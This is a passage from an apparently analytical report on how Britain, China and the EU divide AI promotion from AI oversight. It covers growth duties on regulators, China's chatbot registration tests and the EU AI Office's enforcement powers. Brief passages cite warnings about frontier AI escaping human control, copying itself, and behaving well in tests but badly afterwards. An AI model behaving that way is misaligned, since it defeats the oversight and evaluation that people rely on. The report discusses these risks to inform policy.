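The financial objective requires regulators to act to support growth, whereas section 108 requires them only to consider it. The objective doesn't allow them to sacrifice consumer protection or financial stability. Suppose two possible rules for AI financial advisers protect customers equally well, but one costs the industry £10 million a year and the other £2 million. The FCA should choose the cheaper rule. If that rule protected customers slightly less, the objective wouldn't require the FCA to choose it. The FCA will seldom know whether two rules for a new technology protect people equally well, so the objective's effect depends heavily on how the FCA treats that uncertainty.

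Of the three, the financial objective is the closest to a combined mandate, because it specifically mentions the competitiveness of the financial services sector. The innovation duty probably changes less. The ICO already had the growth duty, and the 2025 Act lists innovation alongside public security, crime prevention and children's need for special protection, so a regulator could find as much support in the list for restricting an AI product as for approving it.

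### How ministers make a weak duty stronger

On 24 December 2024 the Prime Minister, the Chancellor and the Business Secretary wrote to Ofcom to ask what it was doing to support growth and what more it could do. They sent similar letters to other regulators. Dawes and Grade (2025), Ofcom's chief executive and its chair at the time, replied on 15 January that good regulation and growth "go hand in hand".

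Later letters were more specific. In January 2026, three cabinet ministers wrote to the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's air safety regulator, under the heading *AI-driven innovation* (Alexander, Kendall and Kyle, 2026). The regulator now has growth goals that include supporting the expansion of Heathrow airport. In June, Kendall wrote to Ofcom about its goals for the year, which the government had developed with the regulator. The first is to "maximise the growth and innovation benefits of AI in telecoms" (Kendall, 2026, *Ofcom growth goals*).

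A goal about AI in telecoms is much closer to promotion than section 108 is, because it concerns one technology in one industry. But the tasks it sets are modest. Ofcom has to analyse what people told it about AI's effect on broadband and phone customers, and learn how companies and customers use AI. It would also need this information to oversee AI.

By July 2026, ministers had also held a first round of performance reviews with all the regulators they considered key to growth, according to the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026). A public dashboard shows the regulators' results. Some benefits are easy to count, such as the three to six months that the MHRA and the body that assesses treatments for the health service expect to save by working together on approvals. Prevented injuries are harder to count, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that effort will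 shift towards whatever superiors can measure.

In 2016, Parliament passed a requirement for regulators to report on how the growth duty affected their work, but by May 2024 the government had not brought the requirement into force. The Department for Business and Trade used a non-statutory framework of measures instead.

The government has also promised to cut the administrative cost of regulation for businesses by 25%, or £5.6 billion a year, before the end of this Parliament. By July 2026 it had identified about £2 billion of savings. The largest include digital identity services, simpler company reporting and a map of underground pipes and cables, none of which involves relaxing AI oversight. But the government subtracts the cost of new requirements from its savings, so paperwork from a compulsory AI test would make the target harder to reach.

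Pressure from ministers doesn't reliably produce lighter regulation. The National Audit Office counted ten government-wide initiatives since 2005 to reduce the cost of regulation. In June 2026 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the Treasury and the business department lacked a "robust plan" for the current initiative, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform, MPs warn* (2026).

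### The competition authority's chair

The government put the strongest pressure on a regulator without the growth duty, the CMA. On 21 January 2025, less than a week after Ofcom's reply, the government announced that Marcus Bokkerink was leaving as CMA chair, about halfway through a five-year term. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, became interim chair. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said the post should go to someone who shared the government's strategic direction.

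Other regulators almost certainly understood the message. Section 108 lets a regulator decide how much weight to give growth, but seeing a colleague lose their job may change its chair's decision.

The effect on the CMA's treatment of AI is much less clear. In March 2025, six weeks after the change of chair, it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation under merger law. It had been considering the partnership since December 2023. Critics linked the decision to the change of chair, and the timing does look suspicious. However, the CMA had reached the same conclusion in 2024, while Bokkerink was chair, about Microsoft's partnership with Mistral and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

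The CMA changed its general approach in 2025, promising faster merger reviews and saying that it might leave some global deals to other countries' authorities. But its chief executive had begun to talk more about growth in November 2024, two months before the chair was dismissed and a month after the Prime Minister publicly singled out the CMA. Ministers probably did influence the regulator, but the dismissal was only one part of a year of pressure. These events concerned competition, and replacing the head of a safety regulator for being too careful would be a bigger step for ministers.

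### What changed in the oversight of AI?

In February 2024 the previous government told a group of regulators to publish their AI strategies by the end of April. It wanted them to analyse the risks in their sectors and explain whether they had the skills to deal with them. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 then recommended that regulators publish every year how they had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth. This change in what ministers want reported doesn't show that regulators stopped working on the risks. Comparing the 2024 strategies with the annual reports also can't isolate the effect of the growth duty, because most of the regulators had already been under it for seven years when they wrote the strategies.

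Sandboxes are the clearest addition regulators have made. The MHRA's AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices, has £3.6 million in funding over three years. Its early projects examined problems that a safety regulator has to understand anyway, such as how to catch a language model's errors and how to monitor a device after hospitals start using it, although the government's description of it as a clearer route to market makes it sound promotional. The FCA offers firms a place to experiment with AI and a scheme for testing it in live markets. Neither is evidence that the regulator lowered a standard.

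Public bodies have cited growth in support of both issuing new AI guidance and relying on existing rules. HSE plans to publish an explanation of how health and safety law applies to AI and robots, and the government lists this as a contribution to growth because it gives businesses more certainty. The FCA has said it doesn't plan extra rules for AI, and defends relying on existing ones partly as a way to support growth and innovation. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach that could expose consumers to serious harm.

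The FCA's decision is probably the best example of a regulator holding back AI oversight and defending that choice on growth grounds. But the FCA might well have made the same choice without the 2023 objective, because it has long preferred broad principles to rules for particular technologies, and many firms had told it before 2024 that new AI rules would not help.

Recent enforcement is some evidence that growth duties don't have a strong effect. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom did not have to consider growth, because its online safety work was still exempt. But the ICO, which had both the growth duty and the innovation duty, opened its own investigation into X and Grok's developer, xAI, the following month. Ministers don't always press regulators to be lenient, and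 in this case they wanted Ofcom to move faster. They may be less willing to press for enforcement when the harm is less visible and the company is planning a large British data centre.

That same January, Ofcom told ministers that its work on growth would accompany tougher action on online safety without weakening it, according to MLex's *UK regulator Ofcom updates growth agenda amid expanding online safety burden* (2026). Ofcom must also consider the government's priorities for online safety. One of these is to produce growth by encouraging new safety technology, so the two aims are easy to combine in that area.

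Nobody has good evidence about the overall effect. The regulators that told the National Audit Office they were implementing the growth duty were reporting on their own work, and the auditors could not determine whether the duty had materially affected growth. Figueiredo (2026) found that neither Ofcom nor the ICO had provided much evidence of results, and that companies struggled to work out what the focus on growth would mean for enforcement. If the duty has no visible effect on growth, it may not be reducing protection much either, although it could reduce protection somewhat without producing growth.

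The end of Ofcom's exemption allows a better test of the growth duty's effect than most. Researchers could compare how often Ofcom opened online safety investigations, and how large its fines were, before and after 5 April 2026. They could then check whether its telecoms enforcement, where the duty has applied since 2024, changed in the same way. The comparison would be rough because Ofcom was still bringing parts of the online safety law into force during those years.

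### Too much regulation or too little?

Kingman and Vadera (2026), a former senior Treasury official and a former minister, argue in the King's College London paper *Taming Leviathan* that regulators still impose far too much cost. They say rules pile up because a department gets credit for acting when it writes a new one, while the cost falls on businesses, consumers and public services and never appears in the department's budget. They report that the number of regulators has grown by more than 30% since 2000, and that the smallest firms spend about eighteen times as long per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones.

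The figure for small firms is more useful for AI, because a reporting rule that OpenAI's lawyers could handle in a week might occupy a five-person start-up for months. The number of regulators doesn't measure how burdensome their rules are, and some rules help new companies. Kingman and Vadera give the example of Open Banking, which made large banks share customers' account data with rivals, with the customers' consent. It had about 17 million users by April 2026.

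Their argument mirrors the usual case against combined mandates, except that the unseen outcome is a product that nobody launched rather than an accident that never happened. So the argument from incentives isn't enough to establish whether a regulator is too strict or too lenient.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in September. It found that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, although it credited ministers with reducing some risks, especially to national security. Many laws and regulators cover some uses of AI, but the committee called the result "patchy and confused", with nobody coordinating it. It heard about AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. AI developers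 can also pass legal liability to the organisations that use their products, which may be less able to find or fix a fault.

The committee blames gaps in the law more than timid regulators. If no regulator has the power to deal with an unfair disciplinary algorithm, repealing section 108 would not help the worker. The growth agenda may still explain why ministers have been slow to fill those gaps, since a new AI law would add to the costs they have promised to cut.

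Both criticisms could be correct. A small company with a harmless product may have to satisfy three regulators while a prisoner has nowhere to complain about a biased algorithm. The proposed solutions conflict more than the criticisms do. Kingman and Vadera want smaller regulators with fewer functions, and a new UK Innovation Office to run sandboxes and help new products reach the market. The committee wants an AI Bill, a new AI regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. A government that created both the Innovation Office and the AI regulator would go some way towards structural separation, because one body would help AI products reach the market and the other would protect people from them.

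So far ministers have moved further towards the first set of proposals. In November they appointed William Sargent to chair a restored Better Regulation Executive, which will oversee the 25% cut, according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026). The month before, Kingman and Vadera had called for such a body with an outside chair.

### The plan for a stronger duty

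Section 108 had not changed by late August 2026, but the government wants to rewrite it. In October 2025, ministers first promised a reform to ensure that regulators "must consider and promote growth", in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 21st October 2025* (2025). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, included a Regulating for Growth Bill.

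According to the July progress report, the bill would require regulators to "actively support economic growth alongside their core responsibilities". Ministers could issue sector-specific statutory instructions, called steers, and regulators would have to report on what they did. The government named HSE as one example of a regulator when it announced the plan, according to City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda*.

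A duty to actively support growth would be much closer to a combined mandate than a duty to consider it. The statutory steers could matter even more than the new wording. Today a minister who wants Ofcom to encourage AI has to send a letter, which Ofcom can decline to follow. A statutory steer would give the minister's view some legal weight. It might also expose ministerial pressure to public scrutiny, since Parliament and the courts could examine a published steer more easily than a conversation. After a meeting in July, Ofcom's chair, Cheshire, thanked ministers for the chance to discuss their priorities, but outsiders know little about what was said.

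Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill* doubts that a stronger duty could achieve much. A regulator has to balance growth against all its other duties, and officials trying to count the duties of Natural England, the conservation regulator, gave up at 400. The paper argues that most regulators already do what they can for growth and could do more only if Parliament relaxed their other duties. If so, the new duty would be fairly harmless, but ministers disappointed by it might try to weaken the protections those other duties provide.

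The bill would move partly in that direction through its sandbox powers, which would let regulators relax rules temporarily while companies test products (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK businesses to get sandboxes, growth duty expands under regulatory reform bill*). John Healey, who became Chancellor after the change of government in July, has backed similar powers, citing delivery robots and medical treatments (HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026)). One use of these powers would be an AI Growth Lab for products that current rules hold back. The government plans to begin with the applications of greatest strategic value to Britain, rather than those regulators understand least, which suggests that the lab's main purpose is to promote AI rather than to help regulators learn about it.

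The government also wants successful pilots to lead more easily to permanent rule changes. Pilots reveal common faults well but can easily miss rare ones. If an AI tool handles 3,000 medical consultations without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Across ten million consultations a year, that would mean 10,000 serious errors. Under pressure from the company, the minister and the public dashboard, a regulator with a duty to support growth would have to decide whether 3,000 consultations without a serious error were enough.

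## How does China divide AI development and AI safety among its agencies?

Like Britain, China leaves most AI oversight to agencies it created for other purposes. The agency with the most power over AI products is mainly concerned with political content, while other agencies are mainly responsible for making the industry grow. The Communist Party sets goals for both growth and safety for all of them, so they are less separate than this division suggests. It is hard to name a Chinese agency that is clearly in charge of the most dangerous abilities of frontier models.

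### Who does what?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls online content. It registers recommendation algorithms and generative AI models, and can order a company to suspend a service. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs industrial policy for the technology sector and writes technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, plans how the economy will adopt AI. The science ministry handles research and research ethics.

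In practice, the agencies' work overlaps a good deal, most obviously on standards. China had written nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to an MIIT vice minister quoted in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The market regulator also leads work on standards. It has led 29 general international AI standards, on subjects including security and trustworthiness, and coordinated another 49 for particular industries, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). A committee guided by the CAC writes the security standards for chatbots.

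In 2023 the science ministry and nine other agencies issued ethics rules that require extra expert review of some AI research, such as work on systems that can sway public opinion. MIIT is now organising AI ethics reviews in several cities, so the same ministry may both promote an AI company and arrange its ethics review.

| Agency | Promotion | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Spreading information technology | Registering algorithms and models, policing content |
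| MIIT | Industrial policy | Technical standards, ethics reviews |
| NDRC | Plans and projects for adopting AI | Planned sandboxes and safety standards |
| Science ministry | Research | Research ethics |
| Market regulator | Standards that help products spread | Standards on security and trustworthiness |
| Public security and state security ministries | No obvious role | Crime and threats to the state |

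### What happened to the strict draft of 2023?

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published draft measures on generative AI. Some of the requirements were nearly impossible to meet. For example, companies would have had to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, although language models learn from billions of web pages that nobody has checked.

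The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the final version of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 13 July 2023, according to China Briefing's *How to Interpret China's First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures*. The signatories included the heads of the NDRC, MIIT, the science ministry and the broadcasting regulator, and the ministers of education and public security. The law-firm network TAG Alliances found the final requirements softer and friendlier to business than the draft.

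| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI to serve the public in China | The same, but with an explicit exemption for research and for tools that do not serve the public |
| Training data | Companies must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to make it more so |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
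| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where existing laws set no penalty | No separate fines |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Must uphold them |
| Development | State support for innovation | "Equal emphasis" on development and security |

The measures don't specify what officials should do when development and security conflict. The American aviation law of 1958 similarly listed promotion and safety without ranking them. The measures do call for "inclusive and prudent" supervision, a phrase Chinese officials use for regulating new industries with some leniency.

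The growth agencies, the NDRC and MIIT, may have weakened the safety rules drafted by the CAC, but the evidence is inconclusive. The CAC published the strict draft alone, and the NDRC and MIIT co-signed the softer version that came out three months later. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, links the change to the leadership's wish to revive the economy after its COVID-19 lockdowns. But the CAC had also spent a month collecting public comments, and even a regulator with no interest in growth might have dropped a rule that nobody could obey.

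The agencies compromised on accuracy, deadlines and fines, but hardly on political content. Both versions ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. So co-signing with agencies that promote growth doesn't necessarily weaken a rule, at least when the Party leadership cares enough about it.

### How Baidu registered Ernie Bot

A company must assess its AI service's security and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any general chatbot could. The measures describe registration as a filing, but in practice a company can't open a chatbot to the Chinese public until the CAC accepts the filing.

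Ernie Bot, made by the search company Baidu, was among the first chatbots that regulators approved. Baidu presented it on 16 March 2023 but opened it only to invited users. The measures took effect on 15 August, and Baidu opened it to everyone on 31 August, after regulators had approved it and several rivals. The CAC wasn't responsible for all of the five-and-a-half-month wait, since Baidu was still improving the product.

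A company applies through the CAC's local office, which for Baidu was the one in Beijing. The local office examines the application and passes it to the national office. Baidu hasn't published its test results, but in February 2024 the cybersecurity standards committee published detailed tests for later applicants:

- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable.
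- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a set that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. This set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.
- Staff check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

The 31 risks include subversion, ethnic hatred, discrimination, theft of business secrets and inaccurate answers. The committee also urged companies to watch for AI that copies itself or helps people make biological weapons, but it set no test for either. A 90% pass rate would be a poor standard for such dangers. The CAC can order corrections if a chatbot gives a politically awkward answer one time in ten, but a chatbot that gave useful help with one in ten requests to make a pathogen would be extremely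 dangerous.

The registration system is strict but has not stopped the industry from growing. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year.

Its larger weakness, for anyone worried about frontier AI, is that a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without registering or going through these tests, because the measures exempt research. This could soon matter a great deal, since the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

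Foreign users of Chinese models are also largely outside the system. Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones, according to research cited in ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). An agency responsible for what people in China read online has much less reason to test those models before release than an agency responsible for catastrophic risks would.

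### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's nearest equivalent to AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Other governments had formed a network of safety institutes without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that the association gave China a way to take part in international discussions of AI safety.

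CnAISDA isn't a new government office. It is a network of existing institutions, most of which IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* had already identified as doing similar work to the British and American institutes. The members include:

- Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number the association uses.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research centre with government backing.
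- Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed research centre.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT.
- The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), also under MIIT.

CCID surprised Singer and colleagues most because it had little connection to AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and does testing for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide office support or represent the development side as a counterweight to the safety researchers. Tsinghua also has close ties to companies. Its best-known computer science course has trained the founders of leading AI start-ups, and Zhipu began at the university.

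The association's name includes both development and safety, but the order depends on the language. The Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", while the English name puts safety first, as foreign safety institutes would hope. The newsletter Geopolitechs notes that the name fits China's long-standing policy of balancing the two aims. It also suggests another explanation, that China's research institutions had no agreed leader on AI safety and the government hadn't yet decided what it wanted.

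CnAISDA can represent China abroad and advise the government. It also gives a platform to experts who take catastrophic risks seriously. One of them, Andrew Yao, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He said in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". These experts are well connected in government, so their advice may have more influence than the association's formal powers alone would give it.

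Singer and colleagues reported in June 2025 that CnAISDA did not test frontier models itself and showed few signs of taking on other domestic work. Geopolitechs described it as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. Its members CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy have tested models for answers that harm China's national image and, in some cases, for help with making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of this testing is sometimes unclear.

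The association also cannot make companies keep their promises. In July 2025 it reissued a set of voluntary safety commitments that CAICT had organised. DeepSeek, whose R1 model had drawn wide attention to Chinese AI that January, was missing from the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. None of the Chinese companies that had signed an earlier international pledge in Seoul had fulfilled it, although foreign companies' compliance was also patchy. However, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a plan for reducing frontier risks along with test results.

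CnAISDA did almost no oversight, so a combined mandate can hardly have distorted it. Having the word "development" in its name may even have helped it win official support, because promoting AI was the leadership's immediate priority in 2025. An association devoted only to catastrophic risks would probably have found that support harder to get.

### Has China separated the two functions?

The CAC is the best evidence that China has separated AI safety from AI development. Its main work is control, not industrial policy, and it can keep a product off the market even when the rest of the government wants Chinese AI to succeed. It made Baidu wait for approval, for example. The separation isn't perfect, since the CAC and the finance ministry set up an investment fund that owns stakes in Chinese technology companies.

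However, the Party leadership oversees both functions. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission, chaired by China's leader, Xi Jinping, that is responsible for both cybersecurity and "informatisation", the spread of information technology. Xi described these in 2014 as two wings of one body. The NDRC and MIIT answer to the State Council, China's cabinet, which follows the same Party leadership.

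In every government, the same leaders are ultimately responsible for both promotion and oversight, but in China outsiders have fewer ways to notice if safety is neglected. Britain's Prime Minister and Business Secretary openly favoured different approaches to AI checks, whereas Chinese ministers rarely contradict the leadership in public, and no opposition can demand to know why a safety agency's budget fell. Separate agencies can still argue in private, and they may have done so over the 2023 draft. But much of the benefit of separation comes from making neglect visible, so China gains less from it.

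Further down the hierarchy, MIIT clearly has a combined mandate. It promotes the technology industry, helps write its standards and organises ethics reviews. The institutes it contributes to CnAISDA are also close to industry.

The other problem is the CAC's idea of safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who promises AI *anquan* may mean a reliable product, a secure network or a secure regime. Singer and colleagues say the security assessments in the 2023 measures focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content. The CAC has since broadened its view, and in September 2025 experts working under its guidance published a framework that covers loss of control over AI and the use of AI to help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is voluntary, whereas companies must go through the political tests before launching a chatbot.

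China has therefore separated AI promotion fairly well from oversight of political content, but much less from oversight of catastrophic risks, because it has barely begun to oversee those risks.

### The planning agency and the AI law

China still had no national law devoted to AI by November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The justice minister had promised earlier that year to speed up research on AI legislation. On 31 July, an NDRC spokesman said the government would move faster on an AI law and wanted AI to develop both quickly and steadily, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*.

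On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on a comprehensive law, with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The government would regularly review the rules and revise those that no longer fitted, according to *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (Zhou, 2026). The government would also push companies to disclose risks and report incidents and security flaws.

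Wang's other promises were meant to ease the burden of regulation. Companies would get transition periods and help with compliance. The NDRC would support sandboxes in different industries, with more room for trial and error, rules on how firms enter and leave, and contingency plans to limit any damage.

Wang also promoted AI that day, describing plans to extend "AI Plus", the national programme for spreading AI through the economy (Zhu, 2026, *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措*). The first targets include mining, work at heights and disaster relief, where machines could spare people dangerous jobs. A second deputy head of the department said at the same press conference that AI and other emerging industries in China could double their combined output to over 10 trillion yuan by 2030. He also mentioned a first group of 136 projects for putting new technologies to use.

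One department of the NDRC therefore plans the spread of AI and announces its safety rules. The NDRC plans most of the economy, and announcing a rule is different from enforcing it, so this overlap is less alarming than it sounds. The sandboxes are more worrying, because somebody has to decide when a trial has gone badly enough to stop. One of AI Plus's numerical targets is more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and an official who has to meet it has a reason to let a doubtful trial continue.

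Wang also promised that agencies would recognise the results of each other's regulatory checks. This would spare companies from repeating the same test for different agencies. But it would also mean that a lenient check by one agency could replace a stricter check by another, which would remove one of the main advantages of having several overseers.

In Zhou's account, Wang promised better coordination between departments but did not name one to enforce the law. The choice of enforcer will largely determine how separate AI safety is from AI development. The CAC has the strongest powers and the most experience of registering models, but its staff know more about content than about weapons or AI agents. MIIT has better technical institutes and a stronger interest in growth. According to a Caixin headline, MIIT reported in October that a 60 billion yuan national AI fund had invested in a group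 of projects. A new regulator would avoid both problems, but it would have to win authority from much older and more powerful agencies.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

Two weeks after Wang's press conference, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much more pessimistic essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. In it, Qing Yuan (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very rapidly, it might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

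According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi repeated the warning on its website on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors were evidently comfortable with it. But jacquesthibs also notes that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for a slowdown.

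The essay's recommendations are also less new than its warning. Qing Yuan calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings, emergency response and continued human control of AI, in wording close to that of the World AI Conference's *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明* (2026), the official statement from the July conference in Shanghai. Qing Yuan also wants the government to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. The Party's journal now publishes more fearful warnings about AI, but its position that development and security belong together has not changed.

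If the leadership shares that fear, the current division of roles will not be enough. The test questions that companies write for registration can catch a chatbot that insults the Party, but are a poor way to catch a model that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards. Someone would have to examine powerful models while companies are still training them or using them internally, and the 2023 measures give no agency that job.

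China could give AI safety oversight to the Ministry of State Security. Its minister, Chen Yixin, called in September for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The ministry has no industry to promote, so this would separate safety from promotion more clearly than giving the job to MIIT. But it is also one of the most secretive parts of the Chinese state, so foreign governments and Chinese citizens would learn little about what it found. The ministry might also be more interested in using a dangerous AI ability than in removing it.

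Diplomacy may also force a decision. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi, President Trump said the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs. CnAISDA's experts could help negotiate the details. But if China promised to keep its companies' models within agreed limits, it would need an agency empowered to inspect them before release, and the American government would want to know which agency that was.

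## Why do other governments put AI oversight in economic and technology ministries?

Many governments have given AI oversight to a ministry that also promotes the AI industry. Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and Singapore have done so to some degree, and the European Union put its AI Office in the department that funds AI projects. They had practical reasons for starting oversight in these ministries, but those reasons are weaker grounds for keeping it there. The AI Office is the most informative case because it has strong legal powers over frontier AI and has started to use them.

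### Why economic ministries got the job

Governments needed people who understood AI, and most of the AI experts they employed worked for technology ministries or laboratories those ministries funded. South Korea housed its AI safety institute in a state-funded electronics laboratory. Japan put its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, part of the industry ministry's network, which already ran exams for IT engineers and advised companies on cybersecurity. Setting up a new organisation would have taken much longer. The EU's anti-money-laundering agency, set up in 2024, will need about four years to become fully operational, according to Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026).

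Governments also thought of AI as an industry long before they worried about its dangers. Canada published a national AI strategy in 2017, mainly to pay for research and attract talent, and announced a safety institute only in 2024. That year's budget included C$2.4 billion for AI, of which the institute received C$50 million, or about 2%.

No existing safety ministry was an obvious alternative. A health ministry can judge a diagnostic tool and a transport ministry can judge a self-driving car, but the same general-purpose model might be used in both. Defence and interior ministries know more about weapons, but they are secretive, and companies might be wary of them. Data protection authorities know how to investigate technology companies, but their main law covers personal data, which instructions for making a pathogen needn't contain.

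Another, less respectable reason is that the ministry in charge of AI policy usually drafts the AI law and can give itself the job of enforcing it. In 2022 Canada's industry ministry proposed a law that would have made its own minister the main AI regulator, with help from a commissioner in the same ministry. Critics objected that the minister was also responsible for promoting the industry. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

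The lack of experts elsewhere is a good reason to start AI oversight in an economic ministry, but those experts can be transferred later. Bruegel notes that the EU created its chemicals agency partly by moving specialists from a Commission research centre to Finland. The lack of a suitable safety ministry is as much a reason to create a new body as to use an existing one.

### The AI Office's two jobs

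The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, created the AI Office in January 2024. It put the office in DG CONNECT, its digital department, and made it subject to that department's annual management plan (European Commission's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office*). The European Parliament had wanted an independent body with its own legal personality, according to Holistic AI's *European Artificial Intelligence Office Established*, but PYMNTS reported that conservative members had objected to the cost of a full agency.

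The AI Office has a combined mandate, which its web page, European Commission's *European AI Office*, sets out openly. It supports the development and adoption of trustworthy AI while protecting people against risks. Its promotional work includes:

- the AI Continent plan of April 2025, which is meant to build up European AI and the computing capacity behind it;
- the Apply AI strategy of October 2025, which encourages businesses, especially small ones, to adopt AI;
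- GenAI4EU, which supports new uses of generative AI in 14 industries and the public sector.

The office has a weak internal separation of oversight from its other work. Two of its six units, "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance", clearly do oversight. The other four cover robotics and research excellence, innovation policy, AI for social purposes, and AI in health.

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers took effect, including over 40 in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the end of July 2026, the Commission announced that 38 more people would monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed earlier recruitment difficulties to low pay, slow procedures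 and pressure to hire from a range of member states, and reported that the safety unit had no head at the time.

The anti-money-laundering agency's staffing is a rough guide to how many people supervision takes. The agency expects to have about 400 staff, half of whom will directly supervise 40 financial groups. That is five supervisors per group. At that ratio, the 40 people in the safety unit could cover eight AI developers. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

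### What can the AI Office make a company do?

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, gives the Commission powers over developers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. They took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three steps:

1. The office can demand documents and information, such as a summary of a model's training data.
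2. If these aren't enough, or independent scientists advising the office warn of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose a fine just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. AISI and the American centre have no comparable power.

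The AI Office prefers to resolve problems through discussion before using its enforcement powers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, calls technical discussions with companies the office's "first tool of choice" and says they are expected to continue much as before. This approach may be sensible, since companies have voluntarily shared a good deal with AISI, but the discussions could also continue indefinitely without a decision. The law partly guards against that by letting the Commission make a company's promises to reduce a serious risk legally binding.

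### How independent is it?

The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but the AI Office is part of the Commission. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) calls the office a "quasi-agency", meaning it has some freedom in its daily work but no formal independence. EU commissioners also negotiate trade deals, set industrial policy and want Europe to rely less on foreign technology.

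These aims can distort enforcement. Bruegel warns that the Commission might be too lenient with American companies to avoid tariffs, or treat them unfairly to help European ones. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025, lawmakers who had helped write the AI Act already feared that the Commission was weakening parts of it under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration.

Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why independence might help against trade threats. Suppose enforcing a rule is worth 3 to the EU, and a trade war would cost it 5. If the United States is certain to retaliate, enforcing the rule leaves the EU with −2, so the Commission does better by giving way. But if an independent agency will enforce the rule regardless, the United States has less reason to impose a tariff, because it can't prevent enforcement and would only add the cost of a trade war to what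 American companies lose from the rule.

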